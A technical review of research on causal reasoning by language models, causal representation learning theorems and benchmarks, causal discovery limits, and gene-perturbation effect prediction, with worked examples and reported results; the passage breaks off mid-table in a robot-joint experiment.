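With B and κ equal to 1, the gap between the scores can be at most 0.2 when δ is 0.02, and 0.02 when δ is 0.0002. Larger graphs make the right and wrong answers look more alike, which makes them harder for the model to separate. But the theorem assumes that training barely changes the model's internal features, which may not be true of large language models.

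The paper's main example doesn't support its argument. The chain V₁ → V₂ → V₃ and the fork V₁ ← V₂ → V₃ imply the same independences, so no method can distinguish them from that information alone. The paper treats them as graphs that a good model should tell apart, but a model's output is correct if it states that the evidence doesn't determine the answer.

In their proposed method, a language model suggests several graphs, and a separate program chooses questions whose answers differ between the graphs. For the chain and the fork, the program could ask whether V₃ would change if someone set V₁. The language model answers, and the program updates the probability of each graph. If the answers are right 80% of the time, each "yes" multiplies the odds of the chain against the fork by 0.8/0.2, or 4.

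However, nobody actually sets V₁. The language model answers from the description it started with, so its answer is a guess when that description fits both graphs. Asking again doesn't help if the model keeps making the same mistake. In the larger of the paper's two tests, which has up to 24 variables, every correct answer is negative, so a program that rejected every claim would get a perfect score. The method's advantage over trained models on that test is therefore weak evidence that it finds causes.

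Leban and colleagues describe two newer benchmarks in which a model can run real experiments, which give it information it didn't have. In CausaLab, the model can make a limited number of interventions in a simulated laboratory, and must work out the mechanisms and predict new results. In CausalGame, it investigates one of 14 game worlds with noisy measurements and writes a report, which is scored on whether the evidence supports its causal claims. These benchmarks are closer to the setup in the passive learning paper, where a model that learned from records has to do its own experiments.

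### Advice without causal caution

A model that can recognise a confounder may still not mention it when giving advice. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) tested this with six scenarios about companies adopting generative AI. Each described a correlation that was not enough evidence to establish a cause. For example, a company might find that employees who use AI more get better results, but this may be because its best employees were the first to try it.

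Four models received each scenario in two forms, one asking for academic scrutiny and the other for practical advice. An answer counted as cautious if it said that the evidence was insufficient, named a specific problem such as confounding, and suggested how to check. Depending on the model, 91.7% to 100% of the academic answers were cautious, compared with 6.7% to 18.3% of the practical ones. When the practical prompt asked for a concrete recommendation or an explanation to justify one, 1 answer in 200 was cautious.

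The standard is demanding for short business advice, and an answer that recommended a small trial without explaining why might fail it. All the scenarios also concern the same topic. But the difference is very large and appeared in all four models (GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6).

Okumura then asked the models to reconsider their practical advice "from the perspective of causal relationships". This restored caution in 71.4% to 100% of cases, so the models could still identify the problem when prompted. But the prompt indicates what to look for, and a manager who doesn't suspect a confounder is unlikely to use it. Okumura suggests having one AI agent propose a course of action and another check its causal assumptions, which would make the check a regular step.

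## Theorems on recovering hidden causes from raw data

CLadder's questions and Okumura's scenarios name every variable that matters, but a camera records only thousands of pixel values. *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Moran and Aragam, 2026) points out that changing one pixel is rarely a meaningful intervention. Causal representation learning (CRL) is the attempt to find the causal variables, such as the positions of the objects in view, and the links between them.

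Formally, hidden variables Z = (Z₁, …, Z<sub>d</sub>) follow a structural causal model, and an unknown mixing function g turns them into the data:

$$X=g(Z)$$

Researchers see only X. From it, they want to learn an encoder, which turns each X into numbers Ẑ that match the hidden variables Z, and the causal graph over Z. In one of Moran and Aragam's examples, X is the activity of many genes in a cell, and Z is a small number of biological processes that each affect a group of genes.

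### Why raw data alone are not enough

Suppose Z₁ and Z₂ are independent and each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Now define two new variables:

$$Z_1'=\frac{Z_1+Z_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad Z_2'=\frac{Z_1-Z_2}{\sqrt2}$$

These are also independent and follow bell curves with mean 0 and variance 1. A plot of Z₁ against Z₂ is a round cloud of points, and a plot of the new variables is the same cloud turned by 45 degrees. Since we can calculate Z₁ and Z₂ from the new variables, some other mixing function produces exactly the same X from them. No amount of data can show which pair is real, but the choice matters for interventions. Raising Z₁ by 1 raises both Z₁′ and Z₂′ by 0.71, so changing one variable in the first pair looks like changing two in the second.

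Causal links can disappear in the same way. If Z₂ = Z₁ + ε₂, the data also fit a model in which Z₁ and ε₂ are unconnected hidden variables and the mixing function adds them.

If the mixing is linear, the problem goes away when the independent variables don't follow bell curves, as Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023) explain in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*. For example, two independent variables that are equally likely to take any value from −1 to 1 form a square cloud of points, which looks different when rotated.

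Nonlinear mixing removes this clue. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (Ng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1999 result by Hyvärinen and Pajunen that very different hidden variables can then explain the same data equally well. For example, suppose we pick any two pixels and replace the second pixel's value with its percentile among images that have the same first pixel. That percentile is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 whatever the first pixel is, so it is independent of the first pixel. Any pixel could therefore count as a hidden cause if independence were the only test.

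*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves a general version for any two or more independent factors with a smooth enough distribution. Other factors with the same distribution always fit the data equally well, and each new factor depends on every old one. The proof constructs the new factors by converting each old factor's percentile to the matching point on a bell curve, rotating, and converting back. For example, a 45-degree rotation can move a case at the 84th percentile of one factor and the median of the other to the 76th percentile of both new factors.

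Locatello and colleagues concluded that learning separate factors from unlabelled data requires assumptions about both the model and the data. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer version of the work, notes that the task may still be possible in practice if real data have structure that the right assumptions can exploit. But in the experiments, there seemed to be no way without labels to tell which models had separated the factors well.

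### What counts as recovery

Even with good assumptions, data can't reveal what a hidden variable is called or what units it has. Researchers therefore accept some differences between Ẑ and Z. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) define the two main standards in *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning*. In component-wise recovery, each learned number depends on exactly one hidden variable:

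$$\hat Z_j=\psi_j\big(Z_{\pi(j)}\big)$$

Here π reorders the variables and ψ<sub>j</sub> is any invertible function, such as cubing. If every ψ<sub>j</sub> only multiplies by a constant, the variables are recovered up to permutation and rescaling.

Block recovery is a weaker result in which a group of learned numbers contains all the information about a group of hidden variables and none about the others, but the variables within the group may stay mixed. For example, two learned numbers might together give a ball's position, although each depends on both its height and horizontal position.

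### Information that rules out the wrong variables

Several kinds of extra information can make the hidden variables identifiable:

| Extra information | Main assumption | What researchers can recover |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Variables are independent given the label, and their distributions differ enough between labels | Each variable, up to order and an invertible function |
| Time | No variable affects another within one time step | Variables that an action changed, separately from the rest |
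| Several views | Researchers know which views share some variables exactly | The shared variables as a block, or each one if the overlaps single it out |
| Sparse change | Each change affects few variables or few causal links | Each variable, if the changes differ enough |
| Interventions | Every hidden variable is the target in some dataset | At best, each variable up to order and scale |

The 45-degree rotation shows how labels help. Suppose Z₁ and Z₂ both have variance 1 in daytime pictures, but Z₁ has variance 4 at night. At night, the rotated variables have a covariance of 1.5, so only the original pair is independent under both labels. However, this method assumes that the label explains any correlation between the variables, which is often false when one variable causes the other.

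Data recorded over time can help in a similar way. If Z₁ changes slowly and Z₂ changes quickly, their correlations with their own previous values might be 0.9 and 0.1. Z₁′ then has a correlation of 0.4 with the previous value of Z₂′, although neither true variable predicts the other. Hyvärinen's *Publications* lists a 2017 method that uses this kind of pattern to recover independent variables after nonlinear mixing. For causally linked variables, *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle* (Yao, Rancati and colleagues, 2024) reports that existing theorems separate the variables an action changed from those that followed their usual course.

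With several views, researchers look for what stays the same. If two photographs share an object's shape and colour but not its position, learned numbers that are always the same for both can depend only on shape and colour. If another pair shares only shape and position, shape is the only variable that both pairs share. In the lecture *Causal Representation Learning*, Magliacane (2026) presents a 2020 theorem based on this idea. It shows that each variable can be recovered separately if it is the only one that two pairs of views both share, and if the learner knows how many variables each pair shares.

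Sparse changes can help a learner identify the true variables. Moving a robot's finger changes many pixels but only one true variable. In a rotated description, where each variable is a mixture of two true ones, the same movement would change both variables. A learner trained to minimise the number of variables that change will therefore favour the true description.

An intervention on one hidden variable doesn't change the distribution of any variable that isn't downstream of it. If the intervened variable were mixed into one of those other variables, the intervention would usually change that variable's distribution too. How much researchers can recover depends on what the intervention does and on what they assume about g and the causal model.

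### A theorem for linear causes and nonlinear mixing

Buchholz, Rajendran and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing*, assume that the hidden variables follow a linear model with bell-curve noise:

$$Z=AZ+D^{1/2}\varepsilon$$

A contains the effect of each variable on each other one, and these effects form no loops. D contains the noise variances, and the entries of ε are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The mixing function can be any smooth function that maps different values of Z to different values of X, so it can be as complicated as a deep neural network.

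The learner's input is one dataset from the undisturbed system and at least one more for each hidden variable. In each additional dataset, an intervention cuts one hidden variable off from its causes and gives it fresh noise, possibly with a new mean or variance. The input identifies the undisturbed dataset but not the variable each intervention changed, and it never includes the same case both with and without an intervention.

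Under these assumptions, the datasets determine the hidden variables up to permutation and rescaling. They also determine the causal graph and which variable each intervention changed, up to relabeling of the variables.

The proof compares the probability density p<sub>i</sub> of the data after intervention i with the undisturbed density p₀. Mixing stretches some regions of the hidden space and compresses others, but it does so equally in both datasets, so the distortion cancels:

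$$\ln p_i(x)-\ln p_0(x)=\text{a quadratic function of } g^{-1}(x)$$

The squared terms involve at most one direction in the hidden space if the target has no causes among the hidden variables, and at most two otherwise. Buchholz and colleagues start with the variables that have no causes and work down the graph, showing that any encoder consistent with all the datasets is correct up to a linear transformation. They then use an earlier theorem about linear mixing to separate the individual variables.

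Counterexamples show that full recovery can fail under weaker assumptions. If an intervention changes a variable's dependence on its causes without removing that dependence, the data determine which variables are upstream of which, but not the full graph or the variables themselves. If every intervention changes only the noise, any causal graph fits the data.

Setting each variable to a constant isn't enough to recover the hidden causes. Each resulting dataset covers only a thin slice of the hidden space, and an encoder can distort the regions between slices without changing any of the datasets. Giving each variable random values covers those regions too. The bell-curve assumption also matters, because with evenly spread noise, two unconnected variables can produce the same three datasets as two variables where one causes the other.

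### Training an encoder on two hidden variables

Suppose X is a picture of a ball whose horizontal position Z₁ affects its height Z₂:

$$Z_1=\varepsilon_1,\qquad Z_2=Z_1+\varepsilon_2$$

Both noise terms have variance 1. In the first intervened dataset, Z₁ has mean 2 instead of 0. In the second, Z₂ has mean 2 and variance 1 and no longer depends on Z₁. The log-odds that a picture comes from each of these datasets, rather than from the undisturbed one, are:

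$$\ln\frac{p_1}{p_0}=2z_1-2,\qquad \ln\frac{p_2}{p_0}=-\tfrac12z_2^2+2z_2-2+\tfrac12(z_2-z_1)^2$$

The method uses contrastive training, in which a network learns by telling datasets apart. The network first turns each picture into two numbers, h₁ and h₂. We can use h₁ for whichever variable the first intervention changed, since the names are arbitrary. A final layer then estimates the log-odds for dataset i with a formula of the same form:

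$$L_i(x)=\alpha_i-\beta_i h_i^2+\gamma_i h_i+\tfrac12(w_i\cdot h)^2$$

The network receives pictures, half from the undisturbed dataset and half from dataset i, and predicts which dataset each came from. It converts L<sub>i</sub> into a probability, e<sup>L<sub>i</sub></sup>/(1 + e<sup>L<sub>i</sub></sup>). For a ball at z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 2, the true log-odds are 0 for the first dataset and 0.5 for the second, so the best predictions are 50% and 62%. Training adjusts the network and the numbers α, β, γ and w together to make the predictions as accurate as possible.

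The formula matches the true log-odds if h₁ = z₁ and h₂ = z₂. Suppose the network had instead learned h₁ = z₁ + z₂ and h₂ = z₂. The true log-odds for the first dataset would then be 2h₁ − 2h₂ − 2. L₁ has no term that is a constant multiple of h₂, so it can't equal this, and the network's guesses would be less accurate.

We can read the graph from the weights w. In the correct solution, w₂ = (−1, 1), so w₂ · h = z₂ − z₁, which is the noise in the ball's height. Z₁ therefore affects Z₂ with strength 1. Since w₁ = (1, 0), Z₂ does not affect Z₁. During training, Buchholz and colleagues also penalise loops and unnecessary links.

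In simulations with ten hidden variables, 100 observed ones and nonlinear mixing, the learned variables had an average correlation of 0.98 with the true ones. The learned graphs had 1.6 errors on average, compared with about 19 for a graph with no links. For computer-drawn pictures of ten balls, with 20 hidden coordinates, the correlation was 0.89 and there were 11 errors, compared with 37 for a graph with no links.

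The method often fails when interventions change the variance of a variable but not its mean. For a variable with no causes, z = 1 and z = −1 then have the same log-odds, and the network tended to learn |Z| instead of Z. The theorem still guarantees that the data identify Z, but training gets stuck before finding it.

### Unknown and overlapping interventions

Other methods use the score, which is the gradient of the log probability density. In the ball example, ln p(z) is the sum of ln p(z₁) and ln p(z₂ | z₁). An intervention on Z₁ changes only the first term, so the score changes only in the z₁ direction. An intervention on Z₂ changes the second term, which involves both variables. In general, the score changes only in the directions of the target and its direct causes, so researchers can search for an encoder that makes the changes follow this pattern.

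According to Ng and colleagues, a score-based result by Varici and colleagues handles interventions that weaken a dependence without removing it. With linear mixing, it recovers the full graph if the causal relations are suitably nonlinear, but in general it recovers only which variables are upstream of which. Some theorems for nonlinear mixing require two interventions on each variable and knowledge of which datasets share a target. Ng and colleagues prove that, if each intervention has a single target, knowing which datasets share a target is equivalent to knowing all the targets up to a relabeling of the variables.

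Their own theorem does not require this knowledge. Each environment, meaning each source of data, can differ through changes to several variables at once, and the mixing can be nonlinear. They assume that each variable is a function of its causes plus bell-curve noise. In a simple case with Z₂ = f(Z₁) + noise, the log density contains:

$$-\frac{(z_2-f(z_1))^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

This is quadratic in z₂, but usually not in z₁ if f is curved. We can therefore use third derivatives to find which variable is at the end of a causal chain. Repeating this step on the remaining variables gives the whole graph.

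The variables themselves may stay partly mixed. Each learned variable can include any direct cause that also directly affects all of that variable's effects. Z₂ has no effects here, so its learned version may include Z₁, but the learned version of Z₁ is unmixed.

This generality requires much more varied data. Under the paper's conditions, even two variables with one link need at least eight environments, while Buchholz and colleagues need three datasets. The environments must also differ in their third derivatives, which are all zero in a linear model with bell-curve noise, so the new theorem doesn't replace the one for linear causes.

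### Finding the variables without a causal intervention

Yao and colleagues show that about 30 of these results follow from one principle. Suppose researchers know that some property of a group of hidden variables is the same across certain datasets or views, and that mixing in any other variable would break it. An encoder then recovers the group as a block if it preserves this property and keeps all the information about the group. In paired photographs the property is the variables' exact values, while after an intervention it can be their distribution. Variables outside every such group generally can't be recovered. One exception is variables that are independent of the recovered ones, provided the encoder loses no information.

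The shared property doesn't have to come from a causal intervention. Yao and colleagues showed this by simulating the chain Z₁ → Z₂ → Z₃ and replacing Z₂ with new random values while Z₃ continued to follow the old ones. No real intervention on Z₂ could do this, because it would also change Z₃. The encoder still recovered Z₁ and Z₃ as a block. Its output explained 86% of the variation in Z₁ and 87% in Z₃, but only 7% in Z₂.

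An encoder can therefore find the right variables without any information about how they affect one another. Learning the graph requires further causal assumptions, for example that the changes between datasets are real interventions.

### When a recovered variable is good enough to use

Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis*, treat each learned variable as a measurement of a hidden one and ask whether it can replace the hidden variable in a particular calculation. Any invertible function of a confounder can replace it in back-door adjustment, because the adjustment averages over the confounder's values and relabelling them doesn't change the average. A block of learned variables that mixes several confounders also works if it keeps all their information.

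The scale matters for a treatment or an outcome. If a drug raises Y from 1 to 2 but the encoder outputs Y³, the apparent effect is 7 instead of 1. Researchers need either some direct measurements to set the scale or a quantity that doesn't depend on it, such as mutual information.

The usual ways of evaluating encoders can be misleading because causally linked variables predict one another. If Z₂ = 3Z₁ + noise, where Z₁ and the noise are independent and each have variance 1, an encoder that captures only Z₁ explains 90% of the variance in Z₂. A high correlation with Z₂ does not show that the encoder has recovered Z₂.

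Yao and colleagues propose testing whether a learned variable still depends on each hidden variable when all the others are held fixed. Their score, T-MEX, counts the results that differ from the theory's predictions, so lower is better. In a simulation, a well-trained encoder for Z₁ scored 0.12 on average. A deliberately corrupted version that mixed in Z₂ and Z₃ scored 2.00 and gave more biased estimates of a treatment effect. The usual measure, the share of variation explained, would hardly have revealed the problem, because the corrupted encoder still explained 94% of the variation in Z₁ and less of the variation in Z₂ and Z₃ than the good encoder did. But T-MEX requires the true values of the hidden variables, which researchers usually have only in simulations or specially labelled data.

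### Which assumptions researchers can check

Researchers can guarantee some assumptions by how they collect the data. A photographer who moves only a lamp between two pictures knows that every other factor is the same in both. A biologist who disables a gene knows which gene was disabled, but if that gene takes part in several biological processes, the intervention changes several hidden variables at once. Ng and colleagues note that common methods such as RNA interference also don't fully remove a variable's dependence on its causes. The strongest theorem by Buchholz and colleagues doesn't cover either kind of intervention.

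Whether variables affect one another within a time step depends on the recording interval. The weather station's hourly readings violate the assumption that they do not, but more frequent readings might satisfy it. The requirement that different hidden states produce different data fails whenever one object completely blocks another from view, and no encoder can then recover the blocked object's position from that picture alone.

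The assumptions that the causal relations are linear and that the noise follows a bell curve are harder to check, because nobody observes the hidden variables. Small violations may not matter much. When Buchholz and colleagues replaced bell-curve noise with four other kinds in a five-variable simulation, the average correlation fell from 0.97 to between 0.89 and 0.96. Researchers can also check whether the learned variables follow the assumed model in new data, though this test is better at showing that something is wrong than at confirming that the variables are right.

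Identifiability theorems rule out only wrong models that fit the data exactly. Buchholz and colleagues give the example of a theorem that guarantees recovery if the mixing function is a polynomial, when the same guarantee fails for smooth functions in general. Some wrong smooth function then fits the data perfectly, and polynomials can approximate it arbitrarily closely. A wrong polynomial model can therefore fit almost perfectly, and with limited data, researchers may be unable to distinguish it from the right one.

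## Tests of causal representation learning on known causes

Researchers usually test a new CRL method on data simulated to fit its assumptions. This can confirm the theorem behind the method but doesn't show whether the assumptions hold for a real camera. To test that, they need a real system whose causes they already know. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, used a light tunnel, a long chamber with a lamp at one end and a camera behind two rotating polarisers.

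The tunnel has five controls: the brightness of the lamp's red, green and blue lights, and the angles θ₁ and θ₂ of the polarisers. Turning the polarisers changes how much of the lamp's light gets through to the camera:

$$\text{light at the camera}\;\propto\;\beta_0+\cos^2(\theta_1-\theta_2)$$

β₀ is the small amount of light that leaks through even when the polarisers are at right angles. Brightness depends only on the difference between the angles, but reflections from the polarisers' frames show where each one is. Different settings therefore produce different images, as most CRL theorems require. An ordinary network trained on 5,000 labelled images could read the controls from new images almost perfectly (R² of 0.976, where 1 is perfect).

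Gamella and colleagues chose the settings by computer, using causal models that fitted each method's assumptions. The experiment therefore tests what the methods assume about the step from causes to data, but not whether causes in nature follow such models. They tested one method from each of three families, on real data and on data from a noise-free simulator of the tunnel:

| Method | Extra information | Real data | Simulated data |
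|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | A separate dataset for an intervention on each control | Correlation with true controls 0.285 | 0.891 |
| Temporal | Which control, if any, an intervention changed at each step | R² for the matching control 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Multiview | Which controls each pair of views shares | Colours recovered, angles not | Much the same |

The contrastive method, by Buchholz and colleagues, received 60,000 images, with 10,000 from the undisturbed system and 10,000 for each intervention. On real images, the causal graphs it learned had an average of 7.6 errors, counting a reversed arrow as two, and varied widely between five training runs. On simulated images, the graphs had two errors.

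The temporal method, CITRIS, learned from a sequence of 80,000 recordings. Each group of learned numbers should have predicted one control and no others, but the groups predicted their own controls poorly, and the highest R² for a wrong control was 0.62.

The multiview method compared the images with other sensor readings. It recovered the three colours from the images and a set of light and current sensors, even though those sensors sometimes give similar readings for different colours, which violates the method's assumptions. It failed to recover the polariser angles from the images and the angle sensors, although this task should have been easier because those sensors measure the angles almost directly.

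### Wrong assumptions or failed training

A CRL method can fail because the data violate its assumptions, or because training doesn't find the solution the theorem describes. The contrastive method did well on simulated images, so its training can work in this setting. The method assumes that an image is an exact function of the causes, but the real lamp flickers and the camera adds noise that varies with the polarisers' positions. Gamella and colleagues conclude that the method is very sensitive to this noise. The simulator may also miss other details of the tunnel, so adding realistic noise to the simulated images would test their conclusion more directly.

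Noise can't be the main reason for the other two failures, since both methods did about as badly without it. The multiview method's image network could predict the angles with an R² of 0.993 when trained with labels, but training without labels evidently didn't lead it to that solution. Gamella and colleagues suggest that colours are easier to find because an image stores red, green and blue separately, but they stress that they formed this explanation after seeing the result. They could not explain why CITRIS failed.

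The researchers had reproduced the methods' original experiments, tried many training settings and asked the developers of the contrastive and multiview methods for help, which makes a simple mistake less likely. After discussions with Francesco Locatello and colleagues, they corrected the paper to clarify that different settings produce different images and to fix an incorrect statement about the multiview method's score. Because the controls are correlated, an encoder for the colours can score above zero for the angles without having mixed them in.

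The results cover only one method from each family, chosen partly based on which had usable code. A method that fails on such a simple system will probably fail on harder ones, but one that passes might still fail elsewhere.

### When a high score doesn't mean recovery

The correlation in the table is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), the most common score in this field. It pairs each true variable Z<sub>j</sub> with a different learned number, choosing the pairing π that gives the highest average correlation:

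$$\text{MCC}=\max_\pi\frac1d\sum_{j=1}^d\big|\mathrm{Corr}(Z_j,\hat Z_{\pi(j)})\big|$$

In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) tested this and other scores on artificial encoders they built to be right or wrong in known ways. The encoders were not trained, so any misleading result had to come from the score. Every common score failed in at least one ordinary setting.

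For example, suppose an encoder mixes two variables that each have variance 1:

$$\hat Z_1=3Z_1+2Z_2,\qquad \hat Z_2=2Z_1+3Z_2$$

The encoder's MCC is 0.83 when Z₁ and Z₂ are independent and 0.99 when their correlation is 0.95, although it mixes the variables just as much in both cases. In the experiments, encoders that mixed the variables scored as high as 0.97.

The light-tunnel controls were also correlated, which may have raised both of the contrastive method's scores. If so, the score of 0.285 is an even clearer failure, and the score of 0.891 overstates how well the method separated the simulated controls.

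Even random numbers can produce a fairly high MCC if there are enough of them. With m random learned numbers and n cases, the score grows roughly as √(2 log m / n), which is about 0.37 for 1,000 numbers and 100 cases. The DCI-D score measures whether each learned number helps to predict only one true variable. It can be perfect even when the encoder has lost nine of ten variables. R² was more reliable in most of the tests, but it doesn't distinguish separate variables from mixed ones if a linear formula can recover them.

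Sometimes it isn't clear how many variables an encoder should recover. In an electrical circuit, temperature determines resistance, and current and resistance determine voltage. An encoder that keeps only temperature and current loses no information about these four quantities, but existing scores can't distinguish it from an encoder that leaves out two independent causes.

### Problems with the standard datasets

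*Causal Representation Learning on High-Dimensional Data* (Sadeghi and Abd Almageed, 2026) reviews the datasets that researchers use to compare causal representation learning models. The main source of real images is CelebA, which has over 200,000 photographs of faces. Researchers typically select four yes-or-no attributes and assume a causal graph for them. In one such graph, gender affects whether a person's eyes are open, a link with no scientific basis.

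Another graph implies that age and gender are independent, but they are correlated in the photographs. Some researchers removed photographs until the correlation disappeared. Sadeghi and Abd Almageed think a hidden common cause could explain the correlation, and selection could too, if the women in the collection tend to be younger. They reject age as a cause of baldness because some young people are bald, but this objection is weak, since a cause only has to change the probability of its effect.

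Simulated datasets have known causal graphs, but the four most widely used ones contain no confounders. Which model does best on them can also depend on the measure used. On images of a swinging pendulum, a model called CausalVAE did best on three of the four measures of how well it separated the variables, but it was worse than two simpler models at reproducing the images, with an average score of 0.87 compared with 0.99.

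Sadeghi and Abd Almageed propose combining all the scores into one, which puts CausalVAE last. Their formula is equivalent to averaging the scores, so the ranking depends on which ones researchers include. A biologist looking for causes and a designer editing photographs would reasonably want different weights.

They also ran CausalVAE's published code ten times. On the pendulum images, its average score on one measure of separation was 69, compared with 95 in the original paper, and the best five runs averaged 81. On a second dataset, the average was 57 instead of 72, though the best five runs averaged 74. They couldn't check the original results on faces this way because the code was missing.

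### Finding the graph when the variables are known

Causal discovery works out a causal graph from data on variables researchers have already measured. It should be easier than CRL, which often has to find both the variables and the graph. But *Since Faithfulness Fails* (Olko, Gajewski and colleagues, 2025) found that neural networks often fail at causal discovery even with five variables.

One test used 90 datasets generated from random causal models. The method trained networks to predict each variable from every possible set of causes, then scored every possible graph by how well its networks fitted the data, with a penalty for extra edges. Although the networks were of the same type as the ones that had generated the data, the method found the right answer in only 34 of the 90 cases with 2,500 samples, and in 35 with 8,000. An answer counted as right if it implied the same independences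 as the true graph, since passive data can't narrow the choice further. On average, almost a quarter of the edges were wrong.

The difficulty comes from assuming faithfulness, which means that variables are independent only when the graph implies it. Suppose exercise lowers weight by burning energy but raises it almost as much by increasing appetite. The correlation between exercise and weight might then be only 0.02. With 8,000 people, random error in a correlation is typically about 0.011, so a researcher could barely distinguish this link from no link at all.

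A larger graph has more pairs of variables and more ways for influences to nearly cancel. In random graphs with six variables and few arrows, about half of the models had at least one connection weaker than 0.03. Datasets with weaker connections needed more samples, and in all those that needed 8,000, the weakest connection had an estimated strength below 0.05.

Four published methods, tuned in the same way and tested on graphs with 5, 10 and 30 variables, had similar problems. On the 10-variable graphs, their average F1 scores were between 0.52 and 0.61, where 1 is perfect, and more data brought little consistent improvement.

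Olko and colleagues conclude that this approach is close to its limits and that the field needs a different one. Their evidence supports this for passive data from random causal models. They did not test interventional data, which may remove the need to assume faithfulness. In the exercise example, an experiment could hold food intake fixed and measure the effect of exercise alone. Natural systems might also have fewer near-cancellations than random graphs, although systems that keep something constant, as a thermostat does, might have more.

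### Predicting what happens when a gene changes

Genetics provides large datasets from real interventions. With CRISPR, biologists can raise or lower the activity of a chosen gene and measure how active thousands of other genes are in each cell. No laboratory can test every gene and every combination of genes in every type of cell, so researchers train models to predict the results of untested interventions. Most of these models aren't designed to recover hidden causes, but researchers can use them to test whether a learned representation helps predict the effects of interventions.

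Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared seven deep-learning models with very simple methods. Five were foundation models, which had already learned from measurements of large numbers of cells. In the first task, the models saw the effects of activating 100 single genes and 62 pairs, and had to predict the effects of 62 other pairs. The simple method added up the effects of the two genes:

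$$\hat y_{AB}=y_A+y_B-y_\varnothing$$

Here y<sub>A</sub> is the cell's gene activity, on a logarithmic scale, after an intervention on gene A, and y<sub>∅</sub> is its activity without an intervention. All seven models had substantially larger errors than this formula. The formula can't predict interactions, where two genes together have a different effect from the sum of their separate effects. But the deep models were no better at finding interactions than a method that always predicted no change from normal activity.

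The second task was to predict the effect of lowering the activity of a gene that had not been changed in the training data. None of the deep models consistently beat a simple linear model, or even a method that always predicted the average result of the training interventions.

A linear model that described each intervention using results from interventions on another type of cell did consistently better than the other approaches. What the foundation models had learned from ordinary cell measurements helped only slightly. This fits the causal hierarchy theorem, since data on interventions contain information that passive data may lack. But the two types of cell had also been studied in the same set of experiments, which may explain part of the linear model's advantage.

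The comparison used only four datasets, all from cancer cells. Others had reached similar conclusions, including Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025) in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*. *Systema* reports that simple averages performed about as well as three established models on ten datasets.

### What changed in 2026

Recent work explains why predicting the average does so well. Many interventions cause a similar reaction in the cell, whichever gene they change. If this shared reaction accounts for 80% of the variation in response across genes, and the rest is unrelated to it, a model with no information about which gene was changed can reach a correlation of √0.8, or about 0.89, with the true response by predicting only the shared reaction.

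*AmbiModBench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore measured how much models improved on the average. In RPE1 cells, a fairly simple method based on protein sequences correctly predicted the direction of change for about two more of the 100 most affected genes (2.31 percentage points, 95% interval 1.45 to 3.18). The gain grew with more training data. There was no gain in K562 cells, and the result on a third dataset was unclear. Huang and colleagues also found that shuffling the predictions among the genes doesn't change some common scores, so those scores can't show whether a model has identified the right genes.

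Simple linear models are no longer always the best. *A Pitfall in the Evaluation of Gene Perturbation Models* (Panagopoulos, Omidi and colleagues, 2026) compared eight methods, including two simple averages, on six datasets. A random forest that used a database of known gene functions performed best overall, and one that used a foundation model's description of each gene came second. This suggests that foundation models can contain useful information even if their own predictions are poor.

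The pitfall in the title occurs when testing software treats copies of one prediction as separate measurements. Many models predict one average response, which the software repeats once for each cell in the experiment. The copies contain no new evidence, but in one calculation, 100 of them made the test statistic about 7.6 times as large, so tiny predicted effects could look significant.

The evidence on deep models is still mixed. *The Delta Gap* (2026) reports that predicting the average response gave a correlation of 0.27 with the true effects, compared with 0.08 for a deep model called GEARS and 0.21 for its best variant. Copying the responses of the most similar known interventions would have reached 0.59, but choosing those interventions required the true answers. The training data therefore contained useful examples, but the model could not identify them.

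By contrast, *Gradient-aware modeling advances AI-driven prediction of genetic perturbation effects* describes GARM, a new model that beat a foundation model, a linear model and GEARS on all six datasets by one measure of gene-specific effects. That comparison didn't include the random forest that did best in the later study. A review, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, describes the question as open because the answer depends on the measure.

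Results were also mixed in a large competition. Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* reports that more than 1,200 teams submitted predictions. The models did not yet beat naive methods on every measure, but they had become much better at telling interventions apart and finding the affected genes. Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) sets a harder task, in which models must predict the effects of interventions in six cell types without seeing any intervention in those cells.

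Searching for a treatment often requires the reverse prediction, because a biologist knows what change is needed and must find an intervention that would cause it. *How Far Can Linear Go?* (2026) reports that GEARS and two other models built to predict effects were close to chance at identifying which intervention had caused a response in a new type of cell.

Researchers have also looked inside foundation models for causal links between genes. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability* (2026) concludes that their attention, which controls how information about one gene affects the processing of another, mostly reflects which genes are active together. Two genes may be active together because of a confounder, such as a third gene that controls both. When the researchers compared one model's internal links with the results of real interventions in four datasets,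 the agreement was weak and varied by dataset.

### Reading a robot's joints from images

In 2025, Gamella and colleagues wrote that researchers in the field acknowledged a lack of real-world applications of causal representation learning (CRL). *Block Disentanglement in CRL* (Acartürk, Kulkarni and colleagues, October 2026) is one of the closest attempts since then. It aims to work out the angles of a simulated robot arm's six joints from images, without a label for each image.

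Many earlier theorems require interventions that change one variable at a time, which is hard to arrange with a moving arm. Acartürk and colleagues prove a weaker result for interventions that may change several unknown variables at once. The affected variables can be recovered as a block if the block includes all the causes of its variables and the interventions differ enough from one another to cover every variable in it.

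In their first experiment, each intervention changed a single joint and the data met the stricter assumptions of earlier theorems. The method recovered each joint separately. For comparison, the researchers trained RoboPEPP, an existing system for estimating a robot's pose, with different numbers of labels:

| Training | Typical error, most accurate joint | Typical error, least accurate joint |
|---|---|---|
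| CRL, no labels in training | 7° | 27° |
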